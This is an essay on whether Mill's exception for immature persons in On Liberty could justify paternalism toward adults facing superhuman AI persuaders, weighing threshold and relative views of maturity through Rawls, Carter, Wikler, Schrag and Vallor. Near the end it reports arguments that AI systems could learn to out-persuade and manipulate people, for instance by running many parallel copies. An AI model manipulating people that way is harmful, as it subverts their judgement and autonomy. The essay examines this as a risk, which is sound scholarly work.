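# Mill's maturity exception and people facing superhuman persuaders

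## What Mill excepted from his liberty principle, and why

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) was an English philosopher and economist. His liberty principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), is that people may rightly use power over an adult against that adult's will only to prevent harm to others, never for the adult's own good alone. Mill applied the principle only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excluded children. This limit is called the maturity exception here.

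If an AI system can persuade better than any human, an adult talking with it may be in roughly the position of a child dealing with adults. Someone may then argue that the adult needs the protection a child gets. Whether that argument has any force depends first on whom Mill excepted from his liberty principle and why.

### The principle and the passage that limits it

Mill's liberty principle limits compulsion, which for him includes both legal penalties and what he calls the moral coercion of public opinion. It leaves people free to remonstrate with a man who is ruining himself, to reason with him and to entreat him. Grill (2018) points out in *Paternalism Towards Children* that this holds even when the man would rather not listen. Mill therefore permits persuasion and treats it as the alternative to force. The prospect of a system with extraordinary persuasive power makes that distinction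 harder to defend.

Mill rests the principle on utility rather than abstract right, and by utility he means the lasting interests of human beings as creatures who can improve. Because he defends liberty as a means to improvement, the principle does not apply where liberty cannot serve that end. He describes the protected part of life as conduct that affects only the person himself, or affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", so he can object to fraud without the maturity exception.

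The exception takes up one paragraph of chapter 1 of *On Liberty*. Mill treats it as almost too obvious to state that his doctrine covers only people whose faculties are mature. He does not define maturity, but elsewhere he uses looser phrases for what seems to be the same thing. In chapter 4 he writes of people of full age with "the ordinary amount of understanding", and Szerletics collects other phrases in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*, such as a tolerable amount of common sense and experience. Mill's standard is low, and he set it by comparison with other human beings, since "ordinary" can only mean ordinary for people.

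He then excludes children and young people below the legal age of adulthood. The test is age, so the principle covers a foolish adult but not a precocious minor.

Mill's next clause, about those "still in a state to require being taken care of by others", gives no age. The word "still" suggests people on their way to independence, and the clause most naturally explains why Mill excepts children. But it also fits an adult who never became able to look after himself. Mill certainly meant to cover such adults somewhere, because in his *Principles of Political Economy*, as Szerletics reports, he groups lunatics, idiots and infants as people who may be incapable of judging or acting for themselves, and for whom the policy of leaving people alone breaks down.

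Mill's last exception covers whole peoples living in "backward states of society" in which, he says, the race itself may count as in its nonage, the legal term for being under age. Defenders of colonial rule used this part of the passage.

### Two grounds that can come apart

Mill gives two different reasons for these exclusions and runs them together with the words "for the same reason".

One of Mill's reasons for the exception is that some people need care. He says people who depend on others must be protected "against their own actions as well as against external injury". This reason applies to people who are in danger of harming themselves if left alone.

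The other concerns discussion. Mill writes that liberty as a principle has no application before the time when mankind "have become capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". The exception therefore depends here on whether discussion can improve people, not on danger. Once it can, Mill thinks, forcing people to do something for their own good is no longer justified. Until then, he thinks they can only obey a good ruler, if they can find one.

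A person can fail one of these tests and pass the other. A thoughtful nine-year-old passes the discussion test because she will change her mind when she hears a better argument, but she fails the care test because she may still walk into the road or spend a year's money in an afternoon. An adult with severe memory loss may be in the same position, open to argument in the morning and unable to recall it by evening. A man who holds down a job and raises a family, but has not changed his mind in response to an argument since he was twenty, passes the care test and fails the discussion test. Mill's third group, the adults of the societies that he called backward, also fits this description. They fed and housed themselves, and he excluded them solely because he judged that discussion could not yet improve them.

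The distinction matters for someone facing an AI persuader, who may manage her work, money and health as competently as before. The care ground then gives no reason to class her with children. Any case for doing so would have to rest on the discussion ground, whose wording doesn't fit her easily. Mill excluded peoples whom, on his account, persuasion could not reach, whereas the worry about AI is that it will persuade people too easily. In both cases people would fail to be *improved* by discussion, but Mill was writing only about the first.

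The phrase "free and equal" is also ambiguous. It describes the discussion, whereas the capacity to be improved by such discussion belongs to the participants. If an adult does badly against a vastly more skilled opponent, one could say either that she lacks the capacity or that she has it but the discussion was unequal. The first description points towards treating her as a minor, and the second towards changing the discussion.

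### What the exception permits

Philosophers call the conduct at issue paternalism, which means interfering with someone against their will for their own good. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever acts does so only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote the person's good. Dworkin counts lying and withholding information that the person has a right to have as interference, so a doctor who conceals a diagnosis interferes with a patient, as a legislature that requires helmets interferes with riders. Epistemic paternalism is controlling what information or arguments reach people, without consulting them, so that they form truer beliefs. Blocking an AI system's messages to an adult for the sake of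 that adult's beliefs would be an example.

Under the liberty principle, a mature adult's own good is not a sufficient reason for coercion. For people who fall under the maturity exception, their own good becomes an admissible reason, though it can still be a bad one in a particular case. Dworkin describes this change as a shift in the burden of proof, from those who interfere with an adult of sound mind to those who resist interference with a child. Grill argues that benevolent interference with children needs justification just as much as interference with adults does. He thinks it is justified more often because children are typically less prudent, gain more from being stopped, and are in some respects harmed less by it.

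Mill also allows some protection for adults outside the exception. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* he lets the state require warning labels on poisons, since the buyer cannot want to be ignorant of what he has bought. He also considers people who profit from what they persuade others to do, such as the keeper of a gambling-house. If gambling is lawful, it seems that people must be free to recommend it. But he says one can also argue that nothing is lost when people choose with as little influence as possible from those who stimulate their inclinations for gain. Mill finds considerable force in the second argument but does not decide whether it justifies punishing the keeper while the gambler goes free. He does think that sellers of strong drink have an interest in promoting excess, and that this is a real evil that warrants restrictions and guarantees. Such measures restrict the seller without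 changing the buyer's standing as an adult.

Mill allows power over a people in its nonage only if the end is their improvement and the means are justified by "actually effecting that end", so a despot who means well but fails has no warrant. Once people can be guided to their own improvement by conviction or persuasion, compulsion for their good is no longer admissible, and Mill thought that every nation he was concerned with had reached that point long before. He does not say who should judge whether the improvement has happened, or how the subjects might end the arrangement if it has not. His examples of the right kind of ruler are Akbar, the Mughal emperor, and Charlemagne, and he remarks that a people would be fortunate to find one.

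These conditions fit badly with a permanent protective regime. Mill's despot rules in order to improve his subjects, and his authority ends when he succeeds. If AI systems keep getting more persuasive and people stay roughly as they are, there is no foreseeable point at which people would stop needing protection. Permanent protection would have to be justified by the need for care alone, as it is for a severely disabled adult who needs lifelong care.

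### Adults who seem unfit to govern themselves

In chapter 4, Mill raises an objection that his treatment of children invites. If society owes children protection against themselves, why does it not owe the same to adults who are "equally incapable of self-government"? The objector is thinking of gamblers, drunkards and idlers.

Mill replies that society had absolute power over such people throughout their childhood, and could use those years to try to make them capable of rational conduct. He says it cannot make the next generation perfectly wise, because it is so short of wisdom itself, but it can make that generation as a whole as good as its parents and a little better. If it lets any considerable number grow up "mere children", unable to be moved by rational thought of distant consequences, it is itself to blame. Society already has the power of education and the weight of received opinion,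 and Mill denies that it may also claim a power to command adults in their personal concerns.

Chapter 5 adds a standard of proof. Some reformers wanted fewer beer-houses so that workers would be less tempted to drink. Mill answers that this treats the labouring classes as children. He says nobody who values freedom will accept such treatment until "all efforts have been exhausted" to educate these classes for freedom and someone has definitively proved that they can only be governed as children. He thinks it absurd to suppose that anyone has made such efforts in any case worth considering.

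The argument from childhood is a good reply to a complaint about imprudence. It does not apply to an adult who has lost his faculties through illness, since no schooling would have prevented that. It also weakens when a hazard is new. If a woman of fifty meets a highly persuasive machine, society did not neglect to teach her how to deal with one, because no such machines existed when she was a child. The demand in chapter 5 applies better to new hazards. On Mill's terms, anyone who proposes to govern adults as children because of AI would first have to try to educate them for life with it, and then show that the attempt had failed.

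### Mill and mental incapacity

Many readers take the exception to show that Mill was a soft paternalist. *Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) defines soft paternalism as the doctrine that interference can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. Hard paternalism also allows interference with informed, voluntary choices. Joel Feinberg introduced the distinction more than a century after *On Liberty*, but its standard illustration is Mill's example of a man stepping onto a bridge that others know to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, they may seize him without any real infringement of his liberty, because he does not desire to fall into the river. If there is only a risk, they should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents the full use of his powers of reflection.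 This last condition means that an ordinary adult can temporarily lose the principle's protection.

Szerletics calls this the orthodox reading and argues that it is too simple. Some critics have challenged it by pointing to harder paternalism in Mill. He refused, for example, to let a person sell himself into slavery, and his other works support compulsory education and controls on births. Szerletics instead argues that the line between soft and hard paternalism is unstable, and that Mill had some sense of this.

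The instability arises because voluntariness, autonomy and mental capacity are matters of degree, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. Feinberg used a sliding scale on which how voluntary a choice has to be depends on the magnitude and risk of the harm. Capacity also varies with the decision and with the people around. The English Mental Capacity Act 2005 deems people unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Someone may fail this test for one choice and pass it for another, or pass it with help. Supported decision-making provides such help with understanding and choosing, but leaves the decision to the person helped.

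Szerletics relies on scattered remarks to show that Mill was aware of the problem. Mill ties interference to people's inability to judge, never to a diagnosis as such. He feared that people who did what nobody else does risked a commission *de lunatico*, an inquiry that could cost them their property. He complained that such inquiries pried into the details of daily life and presented anything out of the ordinary to a jury as evidence of insanity. In an 1858 newspaper article, he protested that madhouses treated inmates' sober statements of fact as delusions. In another from 1846, he wrote that insane paupers had suffered more capricious tyranny than any other class of unfortunates.

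This is good evidence that Mill distrusted those who label people incapable and those who hold power over anyone so labelled. It is much weaker evidence that he had doubts about protecting people who really cannot judge for themselves. Szerletics grants that Mill had no real doubts about that, and offers as speculation his own conclusion that Mill would have accepted helping people make decisions as an alternative to deciding for them. Mill's distrust is still relevant to chatbots. Holding a strange belief after long conversations with one does not in itself show that a person is incompetent, and Mill would have been quick to suspect anyone who said it did.

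### How sharp the line between child and adult is

Other critics directly challenge the boundary between childhood and adulthood. Sharon Stanley argues in *John Stuart Mill, Children's Liberty, and the Unraveling of Autonomy* (*Review of Politics*, 2017) that Mill's dividing line is untenable because the discipline and socialisation that children undergo leave them unable, as adults, to reach the autonomy he prescribes. Mill cites the years of absolute power over children as society's fair chance to form independent adults, but Stanley considers those years the reason fully independent adults do not appear. She prefers a relational account, on which people's ability to govern themselves depends on their ties to others. On that account, it is wrong both to deny children liberty flatly and to hold up absolute independence as the ideal for adults.

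Grill reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the abilities of children and adults. He proposes that from about the age of seven, most children have a will that works in basically the same way as a normal adult's, and he cites studies in which children of that age use information intelligently and independently. Adults, meanwhile, seem less capable than philosophers used to assume, since behavioural psychologists have found that they often lack settled preferences and act against those they have. Feinberg held that a fifteen-year-old cannot validly commit himself to buying real estate because he cannot yet fully feel what it will mean over a lifetime. Grill answers that this standard is impossibly high for anyone. He says that sorting people into two classes would make more sense if adults typically reached some maximum of rational capacity, or at least passed a significant threshold.

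Even if the line between adults and children is blurred, that doesn't settle whether to treat adults more like children or children more like adults. Sarah Conly, another philosopher whom Grill discusses, concludes from the same psychology that society should treat adults more like children. Grill suggests the reverse. If the will of an incoherent and suggestible adult still deserves respect, then a child's will also deserves respect, to a degree. The same reply can be made to anyone who compares adults facing AI to children.

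### The question

A superhuman persuader is a system that shifts people's beliefs or choices more than the best human persuaders do under similar conditions. Researchers have already reported AI systems that out-persuade experts. An overwhelming persuader is a hypothetical system that could convince most people of almost anything. No experiment has demonstrated such a system. Guardianship is an arrangement in which one party has authority to make decisions for another, or to control what reaches them, for that person's good. Mill's default was that each adult is "the proper guardian of his own health", which he said included mental health.

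Mill's exception for children might extend to adults who must deal with a superhuman persuader, even though their faculties have not changed. Their own good would then be an admissible reason for controlling what they hear or placing them under a guardian. Whether the exception extends to them depends partly on what maturity is. It may be a fixed minimum of ability, which a person has or lacks however able others are (the threshold view), or fitness for the particular tasks, people and systems that a person has to deal with (the relative view). The answer also depends on two matters of fact: the size and kind of the gap in persuasive power, and whether discussion can still correct people whom an AI system has misled.

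## The view that maturity is a fixed threshold

On the threshold view, an adult who has reached the minimum level of maturity keeps her standing however able the people or machines around her become. A system that can talk her into things has not damaged her memory or her understanding, so if she was an adult before it was built, she still is.

The wording of *On Liberty* supports this view. Mill asks only whether people's own faculties are mature, so a reader who wants maturity to depend on how able other people are has to add a comparison that he left out. Mill knew how widely adults differ in ability. In Chapter 3 he discusses the few people of genius on whom, he thinks, everyone else depends for new ideas, and considers whether their superiority entitles them to rule. He says that all a strong man of genius can claim is "freedom to point out the way", because a power to force others along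 it would stunt them and corrupt him. Even the very large gap in ability between the genius and the average man gives the genius no authority over the average man's own affairs.

The passage is limited as evidence about AI because Mill assumes that the average man can follow a genius "with his eyes open". That assumption would not hold for a persuader that worked by deceit or flattery.

Mill also gives one openly comparative reason for leaving adults alone. In chapter 4 he says that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. A system that has read ten years of a man's messages might reduce that advantage. But Mill is arguing against interference, so he compares the man with whoever proposes to interfere. Here that would be a government or a guardian, and the system's existence does not by itself give them any knowledge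 of the man.

### Equal standing within a range

People's abilities differ in degree, so it is not obvious how those abilities could give them equal standing. The best-known answer comes from the political philosopher Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*. He held that the principles of justice are the ones people would agree on if they did not know their own talents or social position. In his view, these principles protect beings who can form a conception of their own good and can acquire a sense of justice, meaning an effective desire to act on fair principles, at least to a certain minimum degree.

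Anyone who reaches the minimum capacity has a claim to the same liberty as everyone else, and greater capacity does not entitle anyone to more. Rawls gives an example close to the case of a persuader. Some people are more skilled than others at applying principles and "marshaling arguments in particular cases". Rawls calls this skill a natural asset like any other. It may properly qualify someone for a judge's office and its benefits, but it does not change anyone's basic liberties.

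Rawls uses a circle to explain how unequal abilities can support equal status. Some points inside a circle lie nearer the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. In a circle of radius 1 around the origin, for example, (0, 0) and (0.9, 0.3) are both inside because both satisfy x² + y² < 1. Rawls calls being inside the circle a range property, which a thing has in full as long as some underlying quantity falls within certain limits. A defender of the threshold view would say that the arrival of a superhuman persuader leaves other people's maturity unchanged, just as adding a point to the plane, however far out, does not move the existing points.

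Rawls admits that his minimum is vague, but he denies that this is a reason to let people's basic rights vary with their abilities. That is a fair reply to the complaint that any cut-off for maturity is partly arbitrary.

Defenders of adult liberty cannot use Rawls's circle as it stands, though, because children are inside it. He counts a capacity whether or not the person has developed it, and he says that infants and children have basic rights, which parents and guardians normally exercise for them. A person can therefore have equal standing in his sense and still have a guardian. To rule out guardians for adults, a defender has to draw a second, smaller circle around people who have developed their capacities, and then claim for it what Rawls claims for the larger one. Rawls's account of moral development describes one skill that could help define this smaller circle, the skill of working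 out what other people want, believe and intend. He says that adults easily manage this to a minimum degree while children find it hard, and that a manipulator needs the same skill. An adult may therefore at least suspect that someone is manipulating her, which a small child often cannot do.

A second gap is that a range property rules out grading adults, with full liberty for good reasoners and less for poor ones, but does not fix where the boundary lies. Someone could put every adult outside it, on the ground that an AI system outclasses them all about equally, and still be treating them all alike. Rawls's objections to a high boundary are mostly practical. He says that the requirement is "not at all stringent", that the overwhelming majority of people meet it, and that even if justice were owed only to those who did, withholding it from anyone on that ground would put just institutions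 at too great a risk.

Rawls's picture also doesn't explain why anyone should ignore the coordinates when they could easily read them. The political philosopher Ian Carter (2021) answers in *Basic Equality Revisited* that respecting persons involves not acting on assessments of their basic capacities as agents, provided that these are above a minimum. He calls this opacity respect, because it treats a person as opaque once she has passed the minimum. A polling clerk shows this kind of respect by checking that a voter is on the register and then handing her a ballot. If the clerk also asked how well she had followed the campaign, the voter could reasonably feel insulted, even if she had followed it badly.

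Critics suspect that range properties are a way of pretending that people do not differ. Carter replies that range properties are common in social life and depend on lower-level properties that do vary. One can have moral reasons to attend only to the range property without denying that variation. He says that societies construct a person's moral and political status, and that they should base it on the range property rather than on the varying abilities beneath it.

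Opacity respect gives a powerful objection to one kind of protective scheme. If a government tested adults for how easily AI systems could sway them and restricted those who scored badly, it would be doing what Carter rules out, however accurate the test. It is less clear whether opacity respect also rules out a blanket restriction. No individual is tested, but the people who impose the restriction act on a low assessment of everyone's capacities.

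The idea may also apply to the persuader. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, distinguishes a state-only version, in which only the state owes citizens opacity respect, from a twofold version, in which individuals also owe it to each other for basic capacities and the state must extend it to certain non-basic ones. Carter was answering the charge that his account would forbid people's everyday judgements of each other, not discussing AI. But a system that adapts its pitch to each listener has to estimate what will move her. If the twofold version is right, and if her suggestibility counts as a basic capacity, then she has a complaint against the company that runs the system, and that complaint assumes she is a full adult.

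### Ordinary people among the cognitively enhanced

Before persuasive chatbots became a concern, philosophers discussed large gaps in ability between adults using the example of cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs, implants or gene editing to make people more intelligent. Daniel Wikler argued that an enhanced majority would be as justified in restricting the unenhanced for their own good as the majority is now in restricting people it deems incompetent. Gentzel (2023) replies in *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* with "The Liberal Argument to Protect Cognitive 'Normals'". The argument is that classical liberalism authorises competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but does not authorise enhanced people to do the same to people of normal ability.

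Gentzel thus accepts the practice that Wikler starts from, restricting incompetent people, but denies that it justifies enhanced people in restricting normal adults. This asymmetry needs a reason, since in both cases abler people would be restricting less able ones for their own good. On the threshold view, an incompetent person may be restricted because he lacks something he needs in order to decide. The greater ability of the people around him is at most a reason to think that they could help. A normal adult lacks nothing of that kind, so it makes no difference how much abler the enhanced are. Anyone who thinks that competence is relative will reply that this assumes the point at issue.

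In Gentzel's case the enhanced would themselves be the guardians, whereas a superhuman persuader is what people need guarding against, and the guardian would usually be a government staffed by people of ordinary ability. Gentzel's conclusion transfers easily to a proposal that an AI system should govern adults because it reasons better than they do. It transfers less easily to a law restricting what a system may tell adults, because the legislators do not claim to be cleverer than the public. But they would also have trouble arguing that the public is incompetent to deal with the system, since the same argument would apply to them.

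Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, reaches a similar conclusion about equal rights. He imagines a decent liberal democracy in which safe genetic enhancement is open to everyone at a price most people can afford. Trust in institutions is low, and many people refuse enhancement out of what he calls knowledge resistance, the irrational resistance to or avoidance of relevant evidence. Over time the refusers and their descendants become a large underclass with shorter lives and worse jobs. Bognar holds that they could still have the same civil liberties and political rights as everyone else, as people in many countries do now despite large differences in health, provided they can take part in social and political life. Someone who fears AI persuasion will doubt that this condition is met, because a citizen who votes as an AI system has steered her to vote takes part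 only in form.

Bognar also argues that the state should not treat the refusers as incompetent. He holds that they are competent and choose voluntarily, and he doubts that they lack an adequate understanding, since they must have come across the evidence to resist it. Their irrationality is self-inflicted, and treating them as incompetent would be "impermissibly paternalistic and swiftly lead to coercion". This argument protects stubborn believers better than it protects people who have been deceived. Someone misled by an AI system may not have resisted any evidence. She may have followed what looked like good evidence to a false conclusion, in which case her understanding is inadequate through no fault of her own. Even so, the defect lies in that particular choice, so a soft paternalist could stop her from acting on it without concluding anything about her general competence.

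Relational egalitarians, who think equality consists in people not dominating one another, predict that people with radically different capacities will not remain moral equals for long, because one group will come to dominate the other. Bognar treats this as an empirical prediction and leaves it open. He remarks that the unenhanced could become the dominant group if political entrepreneurs exploited their distrust. If the prediction is right, equal legal standing might come to mean very little in practice. But that would be a reason to restrain the dominant group, not to take equal standing away from the people it dominates.

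### Mill's trust in audiences

Mill's case for the threshold is less secure than Rawls's in one respect. Rawls thinks people doubt whether natural abilities can support equality because they assume we should maximise something. If the aim is the greatest total welfare, differences in ability can justify differences in basic rights. Mill's aim is welfare, broadly understood. A utilitarian can still defend a fixed threshold at adulthood as a general rule that does more good than case-by-case judgement, but must abandon it if new facts make its results bad.

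In *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?* (2024), Vincent Blasi, a law professor at Columbia, asks whether digital technology has undermined the empirical assumptions behind Mill's defence of free thought and discussion. He lists several changes that might have done so. Speakers compete harder for attention, which tempts them to exaggerate and simplify. The companies that decide what people see select for clicks, with little regard for accuracy. Opponents can drown out a message by flooding people with others, or silence its author through organised harassment. But people also have so much control over what reaches them that they can screen out challenges to their beliefs, and Blasi thinks this may have made persuasion more difficult. Part of his concern is therefore that some people's minds can't be changed, whereas the worry about superhuman persuaders is that whoever runs them could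 change almost anyone's mind.

Blasi concludes that Mill is not obsolete. On Blasi's reading, Mill defends discussion for its consequences, above all that it keeps public opinion open to correction, and not for the sake of personal autonomy. If Mill's case rested on autonomy, evidence that outside forces increasingly shape people's opinions would damage it badly. Because it rests on consequences, that outside influence is a drawback to weigh against gains such as new voices and easier access to knowledge. To defeat Mill on his own terms, a critic would have to show that discussion of matters of general interest had itself lost much of its value.

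Blasi thinks that regulation consistent with Mill's principles cannot cure every abuse. Disinformation and harassment fall outside what Mill meant by thought and discussion, so they have no absolute protection. But people can also distract and flood an audience with sincere argument sent out on a huge scale. In Blasi's view, the only effective remedy open to Mill in that case is probably an audience that declines to be swayed. Shielding people from dangerous ideas cannot give them the strength of character they need to resist those ideas. Mill relied on the character and judgement of audiences to protect society from new forces in persuasion, and he believed that societies had always had to. He did so in *On Liberty* despite earlier doubts about audiences. Blasi quotes his complaint, made twenty-three years before the book, in 1836, that the public reads too much and too quickly, and that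 whoever speaks most often gains influence over it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Mill was naive about the public, but it is less complete as an answer about AI. Blasi is surely right that shielding people does not build their judgement, but exposure builds it only if they find out when they have gone wrong. A chess player knows when she has lost and can go over the game afterwards, whereas someone misled by a skilled persuader may never find out and may think she reasoned well. Mill held that the whole value of human judgement depends on the fact that it "can be set right when it is wrong", so his trust in audiences depends on something correcting their mistakes after they have been persuaded.

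### Vallor's objection to the word "superhuman"

The comparison with childhood is persuasive partly because the word "superhuman" makes the system sound superior to adults in general. Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, saying that it means "human, but more so". We don't call a cheetah superhuman for outrunning a sprinter, but Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves, doubts and hopes as people do, and more intensely.

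Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, warns that people may lose control to superhuman AI, which he defines as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". At a machine learning conference in September 2023, Vallor asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. She came away convinced that they disagreed about human beings rather than about AI. She writes that if outperforming humans at a task were enough to make a machine superhuman, people could say that silicon superhumans had existed since Colossus, the computer that broke codes for Britain in the Second World War.

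Her argument supports the threshold view, although she does not discuss Mill. Parents have authority over a child because they have more of what the child will need as an adult, such as experience and foresight, and because they care what happens to the child. A system can be better than adults at changing minds without having more of these qualities or caring what happens to them. Confidence tricksters also out-persuade their victims, but courts do not treat the victims as minors for that reason.

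Vallor's argument blocks the step from "better at persuading adults" to "related to adults as adults are to children", but it does not make AI systems any less persuasive. Her claim that they lack any sense of their place in the world is controversial. Even if it is true, a system might change people's beliefs without feeling or understanding anything, and it can be a superhuman persuader without surpassing humans in any other way. Vallor herself thinks that powerful and unreliable systems urgently need governing.

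### Whether the threshold keeps its point

The hardest problem for the threshold view is that people can meet Mill's threshold when his reason for it no longer applies. His reason is that discussion can improve people with mature faculties. Suppose superhuman persuaders produce most of what people read and hear about some subject, and whoever runs them wants sales or votes and does not care whether anyone ends up with true beliefs. People would still have mature faculties, but discussion would no longer improve them.

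A swimming pool might admit anyone over 1.4 metres tall without a companion because the water is 1.2 metres deep and people of that height can stand up in it. If the owner deepens the pool to three metres, adults will still be over 1.4 metres tall but will no longer be able to stand up in it, so it would be odd to keep letting them in alone because of their height.

Defenders of the threshold view have a good reply, which is that people are as mature as they were before. The conditions of discussion have changed, and whoever changed them can change them back. If one side has become overwhelmingly stronger, or is not trying to get at the truth, people no longer have the "free and equal discussion" that Mill had in mind, and the remedy is to repair it. Classifying the weaker side as children would leave the discussion as bad as it was.

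Mill varied the rules of speech with the setting. Blasi recounts that Mill would let anyone say in the press that corn dealers starve the poor, but not shout it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. This restriction doesn't make anyone in the mob a minor, and they remain free to read the same claim in a newspaper. Its purpose is to protect the corn dealer, so the example doesn't justify protecting the mob from itself. Mill also wanted the public to condemn advocates on any side who lacked candour or fair play. Blasi thinks social media platforms act consistently with this when they uphold a norm of truth-telling against disinformation. A rule against deceptive AI persuasion would fit the same pattern, but it would be much harder to justify excluding a system that persuaded people with accurate facts and fair arguments.

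Changing the setting leaves people's standing intact, but it can still be epistemic paternalism. A defender who wants to stay within Mill's principle must justify the change by something other than the listeners' own good, such as deception, harm to other people or the listeners' agreement.

Changing the setting may also prove impossible, for instance because anyone can run a persuasive system on a private computer. Rawls and Carter could still insist on equal standing for adults, since neither makes it depend on what discussion achieves. But a defender who relies on them has given up Mill's argument that liberty does people good.

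## The view that maturity depends on whom one has to deal with

On the relative view, an adult can stop being competent without changing, because her surroundings have become too hard for her. Daniel Wikler bases his claim about an enhanced majority on an argument of this kind, which he developed in "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded" (1979) and in a chapter of the collection *Human Enhancement* (2009). His *Cognitive Disability, Paternalism, and the Global Burden of Disease* (2010) distinguishes two conceptions of competence. Wikler discusses intellectual disability and cognitive enhancement, but his argument also applies fairly easily to AI persuaders.

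### Wikler's argument

In *Future Incompetence*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) quotes Wikler's observation that people with mild or even moderate intellectual disabilities may not seem dull to themselves while they stay on certain farms, but become so as soon as they move to the city. A man who feeds animals and mends fences may never need a lease or a bank account. In the city, with the same abilities, he needs both and could lose his home because he misread a letter. Wikler argues that the abler majority makes society's less able members incompetent by arranging society to suit itself.

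The argument has six steps:

1. An adult is competent if she can manage the ordinary tasks of life in her society without serious risk to herself.
2. The abler majority sets how hard those tasks are, at a level that suits itself.
3. The majority may do this even though it leaves some people unable to manage.
4. Others may supervise the people who cannot manage, and take away some of their rights, in order to protect them.
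5. If most people had their intelligence enhanced, they would set tasks that today's normal adults could not manage.
6. So an enhanced majority could supervise today's normal adults for their own good.

Wikler asks whether enhanced people would be entitled to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humane intentions, and answers "In a word: yes." He adds that humane regimes try to leave people as much free choice as possible while protecting them from serious or irremediable harm.

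Wikler's argument is harder to answer than the claim that clever people may rule the rest. *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* gives the liberal reply that a normal adult keeps her liberties however able other people become. Wikler can agree that competence means reaching a minimum, and that other people's abilities do not directly count against anyone. But his argument is that the enhanced raise this minimum by making life harder.

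His argument also shows how Mill's concern with people who need care could come to cover an ordinary adult. She might manage her money well today but be unable to in ten years, when managing money has become a different task.

Hanson asks paternalists who feel that their superior minds justify ruling other people's lives whether they would accept rule by future people with greatly enhanced minds. A paternalist who says no has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or give up her paternalism. But her refusal does not show that Wikler's argument is bad, since she may be refusing only because she would be the one being ruled. Wikler raises this possibility when he asks whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet".

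When the test is applied to AI, people who exempt themselves fail it. For example, a minister fails if she wants to filter what AI systems tell the public but wants no filter in her own office. If she accepts the filter for herself, she passes, though the filter may still be a bad idea.

### Why the conclusion seems shocking

Many people who accept some supervision of adults with intellectual disabilities, and a great deal of supervision of children, will recoil at the thought of being supervised themselves. In 1977 the philosopher Francis Schrag tried to challenge this reaction by describing a primitive society called the Namuh. One class there makes the other's choices for it, sometimes harshly, and says it does so out of love and concern for the growth of the soul. Schrag expected nearly every modern moral philosopher to condemn this society. He then revealed that the two classes are adults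 and children, and that "Namuh" is "human" spelled backwards.

Schrag complained that even the strongest opponents of paternalism accept it for children without hesitation, and so rely heavily on a distinction they have not examined. He looked for a change that clearly separates older from younger people, bears on whether they can do without paternalistic control, and happens near the usual age of majority, which he took to be twenty-one. He found none. Children learn to walk and talk far too early, and puberty has no obvious bearing on whether they still need such control. Rational judgement does, but it develops too gradually to give a reason for drawing the line near twenty-one rather than at eleven or thirty-one. If the test were earning one's own living, many sick and unemployed adults would fail it, and nobody thinks that is a reason to coerce them.

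He also saw that if authority over children rests on the danger of their bad choices, a sufficiently complex world could put most adults in the position of children, and people with more foresight would be justified in restraining them. He thought the rule that adults need a doctor's authorisation to buy powerful drugs was already a small example of this.

Schrag nevertheless kept a firm boundary between children and adults, though he thought there was a good case for lowering it to fourteen or fifteen. He argued that paternalistic rule over adults would almost certainly degenerate into exploitation, because the rulers would lack the natural sympathy that parents have for their children. This argument does not depend on a sharp difference between the people on either side of the boundary. But Schrag admitted that keeping the boundary was a gamble that most adults would fare reasonably well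 when making their own choices. Persuaders that regularly led adults to ruin would make that gamble riskier, but they would not make would-be guardians any more trustworthy.

Part of the shock may also come from a habit of treating the present human norm as special. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, reports that even people who deny that disability is a misfortune tend to see a moral reason to enhance a fetus that would otherwise have severe cognitive limitations. Most people seem to see no such reason to enhance a normal fetus. The gain in ability might be equally large, but people care a great deal whether it brings someone up to the norm or takes them beyond it.

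Someone with these intuitions will feel that a man who cannot cope in today's city lacks something, but that a normal adult who cannot cope among enhanced people does not. Wikler's argument challenges that feeling. If the ability to cope is what matters, the present norm matters only because people built today's cities around it.

McMahan's cases also help separate a person's competence from her moral status. He discusses human beings whose cognitive capacities and potential are no higher than those of the most developed animals, a far more severe limitation than the one in Wikler's farm example. Most people, he says, would accept killing a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life, but nobody suggests killing a human being with comparable or lower capacities for that purpose. McMahan thinks no one has yet justified this difference. Still, most people evidently do not make the protection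 of someone's life depend on whether she can run it. An adult whom AI persuaders had made incompetent would lose, at most, authority over some of her decisions. Wikler's argument does not imply that her life or interests would count for less.

### Judging what one is told

Adults routinely have to decide what to believe. A woman may have to judge whether the plumber is right that her boiler needs replacing, or whether to believe what the candidate on her doorstep says about the hospital. How hard this is depends on who is talking to her. If systems that can out-argue any expert become a normal part of shopping, voting and taking advice, most adults might be unable to judge what they hear without serious risk. On Wikler's reasoning, someone else might then be justified in supervising what reaches them.

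People who worry about this sometimes compare a superhuman persuader to an adult talking a child into something against the child's interest. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give some reasons to think that a large gap in persuasive ability could open up between AI systems and people. They say that an AI system could learn persuasion by imitating people or through reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding success at a goal. It might then surpass people because it can communicate at high bandwidth and run many copies of itself in parallel. These reasons suggest that a gap is possible, but they don't establish how large it would be. The copies would also give a system an advantage that no adult has over a child, because it could talk to a man, his wife and his doctor at the same time.

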